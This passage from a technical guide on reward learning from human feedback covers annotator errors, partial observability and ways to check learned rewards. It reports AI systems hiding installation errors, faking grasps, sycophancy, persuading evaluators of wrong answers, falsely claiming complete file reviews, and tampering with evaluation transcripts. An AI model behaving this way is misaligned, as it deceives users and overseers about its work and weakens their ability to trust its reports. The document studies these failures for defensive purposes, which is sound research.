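Here $\omega$ is an upper bound on how far any one annotator's answer probabilities deviate from the ideal ones, summed over all rounds. With 10,000 rounds and $\omega = 20$, going from 4 annotators to 100 reduces the first term from 50 to 10, but the 20 remains. Adding annotators averages out random errors but, in the worst case, leaves the systematic ones. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a learner that pools all the answers as if they were unbiased loses on the order of $\omega\sqrt{K}$, or 2,000 with these numbers. These figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the terms compare, not how much a real system would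 lose.

The most effective remedies in these experiments add information that the answers don't contain. Li and colleagues gave the learner the error rate and the fact that errors fell on similar clips. The learner could then train on the pairs least likely to have been answered wrongly, and it consistently outperformed RIME on the walking robot. Real users seldom know this much about their annotators' mistakes, but they can leave out pairs that look nearly identical.

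A rough handwritten reward helped even more in Cao and colleagues' button task. It raised the success rate from 16% to 98.8% with 10% of answers flipped, and from 2.3% to 46% with 15% flipped. The drop from 98.8% to 46% shows that this method still depends on mostly correct answers.

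## When behaviour only looks right to the annotator

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to stop between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be holding the object, and the annotators approved. OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

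Unlike the feeding robot's reward model, which learned a spurious feature from correct answers, the hand's reward model learned accurately from answers that were wrong.

More answers of the same kind would not have helped. From the camera's angle, a real grasp and a fake one looked almost the same, so annotators would approve both about equally often whether they answered 100 questions or 100,000. Unlike random slips, this error does not average out. The usual checks also miss it, because an annotator who sees the same pair twice will give the same answer, other annotators will agree, and the reward model will predict new answers well. A vision-language model judging the same camera image would probably make the same mistake.

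Hovering in front of an object takes much less precise control than closing fingers around it, so if both earn the same reward, the agent will probably discover the fake grasp first.

### What the annotator believes happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of this kind of failure. The agent acts on the full state of the world, but the annotator sees only part of it, such as a video or a log file, and has to guess the rest. Let $R(\tau)$ be the intended total reward of a trajectory $\tau$, and $O(\tau)$ what the annotator sees of it. Let $B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))$ be the probability, in the annotator's mind, that trajectory $\tau'$ produced what they saw. The annotator then judges by the apparent reward:

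$$R_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))\, R(\tau')$$

Lang and colleagues assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with $R_{\text{obs}}$ in place of $R$. If a given trajectory looks the same to the annotator every time, the standard method with unlimited comparisons recovers $R_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant, and the agent learns the policy that looks best to the annotator.

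To describe how this goes wrong, they split the annotator's error into two parts. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average intended reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its average apparent reward. Let $E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which the annotator overestimates its trajectories, and $E^-(\pi)$ the average underestimate. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

Suppose the policy that looks best is worse than the truly best policy. Its $J$ is lower but its $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher, so either $E^+$ must be higher or $E^-$ must be lower. These possibilities correspond to two failures, and Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of them must occur:

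- **Deceptive inflation:** the annotator overestimates the policy more than the truly best one, and it looks better as a result.
- **Overjustification:** the annotator underestimates the policy less than the truly best one, but it earns less of the intended reward, for instance because the agent spends effort on reassuring the annotator.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

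In one of their examples of how inflation arises, an agent has to install drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a package that lets programs compute on the card. The annotator reads only the log. The agent can add a short instruction that suppresses error messages, so that a failed installation does not show up in the log. In the table, when the log reports only the drivers, the annotator thinks there is a 10% chance that it hides a failure.

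| What happens | What the log contains | Intended reward | Apparent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both installations work | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the error appears | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | One success | −5 | 0.4 |
| The agent stops after the drivers | One success | 1 | 0.4 |

The last two rows have the same log, so they have the same apparent reward, $0.1 \times (-5) + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.4$. Suppose CUDA installs correctly half the time. An agent that lets errors appear earns an average of $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-4) = 3.5$, and its apparent reward is the same. An agent that hides errors earns 3.0, but its apparent reward is $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 5.7$. Training on the annotator's answers therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. The answers will also look consistent, because under the formula the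 annotator prefers a hidden failure to a visible one about 99% of the time.

The 10% estimate may have been reasonable before training. After training, whenever the log shows only the drivers, the agent has hidden a failure. If the annotator found this out and raised the estimate above 5/6, or about 83%, hiding errors would no longer benefit the agent. In simulations of this example, the agent's behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted.

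An annotator's suspicion can also teach the agent bad behaviour. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can turn on a long log that the user would rather not read. If the annotator doubts that a silent installation worked, the agent learns to produce the log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Telling annotators to distrust everything they can't see may therefore replace inflation with overjustification.

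A designer who knew what the annotator believed could put those beliefs into the formula. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where the standard method had failed, and the agent found the best policy in three. They attribute one of the three to luck, because the answers still left the reward undetermined. When CUDA installs correctly, for example, the log is the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Only an average reward for the two outcomes can be inferred from the answers, so the learned reward could still be higher for suppressing errors. The simulated annotator's beliefs were also known exactly, whereas a real person's would have to be estimated.

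### Approval and correctness in language models

A person judging a long answer often lacks the time to check it, which can hide mistakes much as a bad camera angle does. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes wrong answers more convincing.

In one task, a language model with 7 billion parameters had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. In the other task, a model wrote programs and received a reward if they passed the two simplest tests. This imitated human evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per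 program in a pilot study.

People then judged the outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five evaluators judged the answers, with access to the passage and three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes per program and the option to run their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgements.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
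|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the first, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test the evaluators wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so less effort doesn't explain the result.

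But the experiment had a serious flaw. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll examined its code in an ICLR Blogposts post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, and found that the reward models never received the passage. The language model received only the first 480 or so tokens (word fragments) of passages that average about 5,000, which was too little to work out the answer in more than 85% of cases. The language model couldn't learn to be right, and the reward model couldn't have recognised a right answer, so persuasive writing was the main thing left to reward.

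The researchers repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They tested only this one setting and did not repeat the human study.

Wen and colleagues replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that training software commonly cuts long inputs. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read it. This is reasonable to study, but their original paper presented the setup as standard practice. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to persuade when neither it nor its judge can find the right answer, but it does not show how large the effect would be in a well-built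 system.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after a model was trained on evaluators' satisfaction, more than 80% of its responses received the top rating. But all four types of misleading language that the researchers measured in its shopping advice also became more common.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. Rewarding approval had made the updated model much more sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

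According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had reason to expect this to help, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a test of each change separately, so the ratings are a likely cause, but nobody outside the company can measure how much they contributed.

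The tests before release mostly looked good. The automated evaluations did not measure sycophancy, and a small group of trial users liked the new model. Those trials relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so they had the same weakness as the new reward. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

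The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

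A small preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this with the same formula as in the earlier example of the worthless answer, in which training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in 30% of its answers, and the reward model gives those answers one extra point. With $\lambda = 1$, the share rises to

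$$\frac{0.3\,e}{0.3\,e + 0.7} \approx 54\%$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the share of agreeing answers rises from 30% to 76%. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop the increase, which in this example is one point. This prevents training from making the model more sycophantic, but it does not reduce the original 30%, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

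### Unfinished work in 2026

Users of AI agents often see only a final report, which may omit or misstate what the agent did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared such reports with records of the agents' actions. They gave 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, five tasks that required reviewing a set of files, such as checking a payment service before release. All the files fitted within the models' memory. They credited an agent with reading a file if even one line unique to that file appeared in the agent's input.

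| Outcome | Share of 1,140 runs |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 13.3% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 18.7% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% |

When agents had missed files, their reports were misleading about 80% of the time, and the rate was above 50% for every model. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review overlooked 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. These figures combine all five tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. Agents that admitted missing files overlooked even more defects, 77%, but their users at least knew to look further.

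The researchers measured these rates on demanding tasks, which they designed because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates may be lower in everyday use. Still, the tasks were feasible and nothing in the instructions encouraged a false report. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes the same behaviour from experience, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks.

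Smyth and colleagues did not test what causes the false reports. Graders during training may have been unable to tell finished work from a convincing account of it. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always finished them, so agents were never penalised for falsely reporting success. In that case, agents would have learned to report success whether or not they had finished, even if graders could see everything they did. Harder training tasks would then help more than giving graders a better view of the work.

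Rewarding honesty directly has not been enough so far. After an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, gave misleading reports in 93.6% of the runs in which they had missed files. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it skipped part of a tedious one.

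### Better views and records

The white lines worked because they made a real grasp look different from a fake one. A second camera or a touch sensor in the fingers might have done the same. OpenAI published no success rates for the hand, so this remedy rests on a single case, but the reasoning is strong. Before collecting thousands of comparisons, a designer can stage a few fake successes and check whether annotators notice them.

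A full record of a software agent's actions serves the same purpose as a better camera. Smyth and colleagues recommend checking the agent's final report against this record, which would show if it claimed to have read a file it never opened. But the agent must not be able to change the record. They cite the evaluation organisation METR's investigation of a 2026 incident in which agents hacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked actions, and agents that expected the scorer to read their transcripts had tried out ways to tamper with them.

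Full records can also be too long for people to read. Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few expensive judgements based on the full record with many cheap ones based on a partial view. In the CUDA example, even a few full inspections would show that failures are missing from the short logs.

### Judging after the consequences

Another option is to ask for feedback later, when the person knows how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a shopping chatbot. For example, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the products' features. If the customer rates the chatbot right after the conversation, a false "yes" earns a better rating than a truthful "no".

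In this method, a language model plays the customer and decides what to buy. The simulated customer judges the chatbot only after a simulation shows whether the product meets the customer's requirement. The simulation may contain errors, but the chatbot's words do not affect them, so raising false hopes does not improve the chatbot's rating.

The researchers then tested the trained chatbots with 200 people. True utility was −1 for buying a product that did not meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The regret rate was based on whether buyers chose to return the product.

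| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Ordinary ratings miss the problem because people liked both chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought (first row). On average, customers of the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing.

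This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies here, but the task suits the method unusually well. A program can easily look up whether a television has 8K resolution. The consequences of encouraging somebody to quit their job may take years to appear and are much harder to simulate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations. Hindsight also helps only if the outcome reveals the fault. A user who later tries to run a program that needs CUDA will discover the hidden failure, but someone who relies on an incomplete security review may never learn what it missed.

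### Help for the evaluator

Tools given to evaluators can miss the same errors as the people using them, as the programming task of Wen and colleagues shows. The students could run any test they liked, but they mostly wrote simple ones, much like the tests that had determined the reward in training. A tool that generated unusual test cases would probably have caught more errors.

Language models can also help by criticising an answer, breaking a task into parts or debating each other in front of the evaluator. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers had rarely tested such help on subtle, misleading errors. They tested a different tool, a probe that reads a model's internal activity for signs that its output is wrong. It worked very well on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the programs that had misled the students.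 This result suggests that researchers should test such tools on errors that people have already missed, as well as on planted errors, which are convenient to use.

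## Checking a learned reward before relying on it

Outside a benchmark, nobody can look up the intended reward and compare it with the learned one. A user has to test the learned reward indirectly, and every test misses some errors. A sensible order is:

1. Measure the reward model's accuracy on comparisons it did not train on.
2. Train a policy on the reward and have people judge what it does, using camera views and questions that played no part in training.
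3. Plot the predicted reward against those judgements over the course of training.
4. Compare the reward's score for the trained policy with its score for behaviour known to be good.
5. Score altered cases, such as attempts with the wrong object or with the steps in the wrong order.
6. Find out which inputs drive the score, and train a fresh agent on the finished reward.

Scoring altered cases requires no training, so a user can do it at the start and repeat it later on the trained policy's behavior.

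### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

If a learned reward model ranks new pairs little better than guessing would, that is a good reason to stop. High accuracy is only weak evidence that the reward is right, since the model that produced the spinning arm in Tien and colleagues' work ranked about 97% of new pairs correctly.

If clips from one attempt appear in both the training and the test data, a model can score well just by recognising the attempt. Lee and colleagues avoided this by testing on task descriptions that were not in the training data. The test clips should also resemble what the policy will do. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a benchmark can mislead when the policy's outputs differ from those in the benchmark.

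An average can hide a serious weakness. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied a simulated robot arm that had to open the middle drawer. They used Robometer to score the arm's attempts before any training on that reward. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure consisted of opening the upper drawer instead, the figure was only 54%. The overall figure is a weighted average:

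$$A = \lambda A_{\text{wrong drawer}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{other failures}}$$

$\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer, about 17% here. The model must therefore have recognised the other failures about 91% of the time. Most of those made little progress and were easy to spot, so they dominated the average.

### Judging what the trained policy does

Luo and colleagues then trained the arm on several rewards. At the start, it opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening the wrong one in 14.1%. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

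| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, larger model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All three rewards would have looked satisfactory if judged only by success counts. On a real arm, training with Robometer raised success from 10.8% to 17.5% of attempts, but it also raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%. Judges should therefore record how attempts fail as well as how often.

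Judges also need information that the training feedback lacked, such as the view from a second camera. Their questions should be specific, such as "Which drawer moved?" or "Did the arm touch anything else?", rather than "Which clip is better?" Judges must also see enough attempts to catch rare faults. A fault that occurs in 5% of attempts has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 attempts, but only a 5% chance of not appearing in 60.

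*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that even careful judging of a policy can give the wrong verdict on its reward. The policy may be bad because the learning algorithm failed to optimise a good reward, and a bad reward can still produce a good policy. Suppose a person likes a clean table best, an untouched table second and a broken glass least, but the learned reward puts the broken glass second. The arm will clean perfectly when it has the cloth, but if it can't find the cloth, it will break the glass rather than leave the table untouched.

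### Plotting predicted reward against judgements

If predicted reward keeps rising while people's ratings stall or fall, the agent is probably exploiting an error. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) plots this pattern for an agent trained on an assembly task with rewards from a vision-language model. The agent collected high predicted reward but never completed the task. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) call the predicted reward in such cases "perceived success". They report that policies quickly learned to exploit rewards from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two general models from 2025.

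If both lines stay low, the agent isn't exploiting the learned reward. The reward may give too little guidance, or the agent may never do anything worth rewarding.

Making the plot takes little human time. A user could save the policy at ten points in training and compare 20 clips from each with clips from the starting policy. Ibarz and colleagues counted 750 comparisons an hour, and at that rate these 200 would take 16 minutes. Using another model as the judge is riskier. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) argues that as a policy improves, its remaining failures are harder for a visual monitor to judge.

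A plot of overall success would not have shown the problem with the drawers either, because success and predicted reward rose together. The plot needs a separate line for each common type of failure.

### Scoring known good behaviour

When a trained policy behaves badly, scoring a few demonstrations with the learned reward can show whether the reward or the training is at fault. Tien and colleagues' learned reward gave the spinning arm an average of 45.0 points but gave only 3.4 to a policy that usually reached the target, so the training had worked but the reward was wrong. If the good behaviour had scored higher, the agent would have failed to find it, and more training or a better algorithm might have helped.

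This is a good reason to collect a few demonstrations even when feedback has replaced them in training. They can be clumsy, because the agent won't imitate them. They only have to be clearly better than the policy's behavior and about as long as its attempts, since total reward grows with the number of steps. If nobody can perform the task, the user can pick the agent's best attempts instead.

A reward can pass this test and still cause harm. Before training, Robometer scored successes at least as highly as wrong-drawer attempts, yet both became more common during training.

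### Probing with altered cases

Reversed, negated, reordered and truncated examples fooled the reward models that Huang and colleagues tested. For the table-cleaning arm, a user could add a film of it wiping the wrong table. The user could also pair a good film with an unrelated instruction, which should lower the score sharply. Zhang and colleagues note that a smooth, plausible reward curve can still be wrong if the model ignores the instruction.

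A learned reward should change very little when the instruction is reworded, but *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that paraphrases can produce contradictory rewards for the same trajectory. If a user can stage mistakes, videos of them are better for checking the reward than reversed videos.

Whether a failure's score is too high depends on what else the policy does. Luo and colleagues start from the formula in which training multiplies the probability of each behaviour by $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is now the strength of the penalty for change. They conclude that a type of failure becomes more common if it scores above the average of the behaviour it could replace.

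Suppose successes and wrong-drawer attempts both score 0.7 and other failures score 0.2. If these three outcomes start at 17%, 14% and 69% of attempts and $\lambda = 0.5$, training raises successes to 30% and wrong-drawer attempts to 25%. If wrong-drawer attempts scored only 0.3, training would instead lower their share to 13%, even though they would still outscore the other failures.

Before any training, a user can therefore sort the starting policy's attempts by type of failure, score them with the learned reward, and predict which failures will become more common. Luo and colleagues used this check to predict which of three object arrangements would cause trouble for a robot arm that had to stack the right cube. Training raised the rate of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they predicted, but not in the other two. The check predicted correctly in all nine of their studies.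 It cannot predict a failure that the starting policy never produces, such as moving a spoon behind somebody's head.

They also found a fix that needs no labels. They re-rendered each attempt with every object not named in the instruction returned to its original place, then scored the new images. In these images, an arm that had opened the wrong drawer seemed to have achieved nothing. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The fix requires a simulator that can redraw the scene, and it would not help when the robot handles the right object badly.

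### Inspecting the inputs

A saliency map shows how much the predicted reward changes when each input changes slightly. For the reaching arm, the map showed that the predicted reward put weight on joint speed and rose as the arm moved away from the target in one direction. A map does not show how far the agent can change an input, so even a small effect deserves attention.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward model trained on an expert's play in a small grid world, where reaching a goal block earned 1 point. The model's predictions closely matched the true reward there, but a saliency map suggested that it had learned a different rule. A test in a changed world with the same goal confirmed this, as the model gave a reward of about 0 when the agent reached the block. Such problems are harder to spot in saliency maps of camera images, because a highlighted patch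 of pixels can mean several things.

### Training a fresh agent

An agent that learns alongside its reward model may behave well even though the finished reward can't be used to train other agents successfully. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this by freezing the reward and training new agents from scratch, as Ibarz and colleagues had done with Atari games.

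The experiment used Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and a program that answered comparisons with realistic random errors. It kept the number of comparisons constant but varied how long the original agent practised between batches, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. With more practice, the original agent did better but the fresh agents did worse. At 8 million steps, most clips showed good running, so the reward model had seen few comparisons of poor running or of the transition from poor to good. A fresh agent starts out running badly, so it has to learn from the reward model's predictions about those stages.

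McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, but keeping early clips in the training data would be an easy precaution. The 2017 Atari procedure discarded older answers, which may have made its reward models harder to reuse.

In a small grid world with two rooms, averaging five reward networks led every fresh agent to do at least as well as the original. With a single network, some did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, because the network predicted high rewards in the room that the original agent rarely visited. This is encouraging, but the task was very simple.

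The length of the retraining matters too. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, fresh policies trained on the corrected rewards did nearly as well as possible in the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task, however, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during reward correction. Retraining is essential for anyone who plans to reuse the reward with a new robot or a stronger algorithm, but someone who only wants the original policy can skip it and discard the reward.

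### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues also found a way to compare two reward functions without training a policy. Their method, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), ignores three differences that normally leave the best policy unchanged: potential shaping, an added constant and scaling by a positive factor.

The calculation first converts each reward to a standard form, which removes shaping and constants:

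$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

$S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn independently at random. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving state $s$, it lowers the first term and the average of $R(s,A,S')$ by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels the change.

For example, suppose a table is either dirty or clean, both states are equally likely in the random draws and $\gamma = 0.5$. Reward A gives 1 point for cleaning the table. Reward B adds shaping with $\Phi = 4$ for a clean table and 0 for a dirty one. They look very different but have the same standard form:

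| Change | Reward A | Reward B | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty to dirty | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |
| Dirty to clean | 1 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Clean to dirty | 0 | −4 | 0.125 |
| Clean to clean | 0 | −2 | −0.125 |

The second step takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, which removes the scale:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

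The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.22 for a correlation of 0.9, 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

Ignoring constants is not always safe. In the earlier example, adding 2 points to every step rewarded the arm for leaving the last crumb on the table. Yet the EPIC distance between the rewards with and without those points is 0 if the chosen transitions include only steps before the episode ends.

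EPIC also needs a reference reward to compare against. A benchmark supplies the true reward. Outside benchmarks, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models that come from different methods or data, reasoning that a large group of models that agree is more likely to be right. But models that learn from the same one-sided recordings may share an error, as the networks in an ensemble can.

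The result can also depend on which transitions go into the correlation. Gleave and colleagues tested several rewards in a maze where an agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. They designed one of these rewards, Mirage, to make the method fail. Mirage matches the true reward almost everywhere but gives a higher reward at a false goal that is hard to reach. The last column shows the true return of new agents trained on each reward, and values closer to zero are better.

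| Reward | Distance, random behaviour | Distance, expert behaviour | Distance, mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Inferred from demonstrations | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

The choice of data changed each learned reward's distance by less than a factor of two and did not change their ranking. But EPIC detected Mirage only with the mixture, which includes some behaviour that gets round the wall and then strays from the goal. The reward inferred from demonstrations is another case of failed retraining, since the policy trained alongside it had a true return of −5.4.

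Very broad data also cause problems. The standard form averages over random pairs of states, including many in which one state could never follow the other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this evaluates a learned reward outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate.

A small distance does limit how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward, but the limit is loose. It is

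$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward and $K$ measures how poorly the chosen transitions cover what the best policies do. If every reward is 1 or −1, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $K = 10$, a distance of 0.01 allows a loss of 32, although the best and worst possible totals are only 40 apart. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of this type is sound, meaning that a small value does not guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. Two rewards can share large values that never affect the choice of policy and disagree about everything else. EPIC is therefore most useful for ranking reward models on a benchmark.

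### Whether offline scores predict trained behaviour

Lee and colleagues report the most favourable robot result. They measured the accuracy of several versions of a reward model on held-out simulated attempts, then trained policies with each version on three tasks. Accuracy and policy performance had a correlation of 0.83. Most versions were snapshots from one model's training, so good and bad ones were probably easier to tell apart than finished models from different developers would be.

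This correlation does not come from RoboRewardBench, their benchmark of real robot videos. On the real arm they compared only two reward models, and the one with the lower benchmark error (0.665 against 0.906) produced the better policies. Liang and colleagues also found that when Robometer's offline scores improved, so did the policies in two simulated tasks. None of these experiments separated types of failure, so their results don't conflict with the drawer results.

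For language models, how well a benchmark predicts a reward model's usefulness depends on how the developer uses the reward. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. It then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. The benchmark identified the poor ones, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 all led to similar results. Some of the highest scorers did badly because they were built on a different base model from the policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found that accuracy predicts best-of-$n$ results better than reinforcement learning results. This makes sense, since best-of-$n$ only chooses among answers that the original model already writes.

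Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found an even weaker link between a reward model's ranking accuracy and how much the language model improved. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 0.8, so the exact figures mean little. Accuracy usually predicted improvement better when the researchers ignored ranking mistakes about bad answers that scored below the policy's average. Such answers rarely become more common during training, which agrees with the rule Luo and colleagues used for robots.

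Offline scores are therefore good for rejecting poor reward models but don't help much in choosing among decent ones. That choice requires a short training run with each candidate, starting from the user's current policy.

### From symptom to next step

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy is close to guessing | Unclear clips, inconsistent answers or too few of them | Repeat some questions and check what annotators can see |
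| The bad policy scores higher than good demonstrations | The reward is wrong | Compare the two directly and add the answers to the training data |
| Good demonstrations score higher than the bad policy | The agent has not found the good behaviour | Improve exploration or start from a demonstration |
| Predicted reward rises while judgements fall | Over-optimisation | Return to the best saved policy and collect feedback on the new behaviour |
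| Success rises along with one type of failure | That failure scores above the policy's average | Add examples of it with low scores, then repeat the check |
| A new camera shows failures that annotators approved | The original view hid them | Change the view and replace the affected answers |
| The original agent works but fresh agents fail | Too few comparisons of early behaviour | Keep early clips and average several networks |
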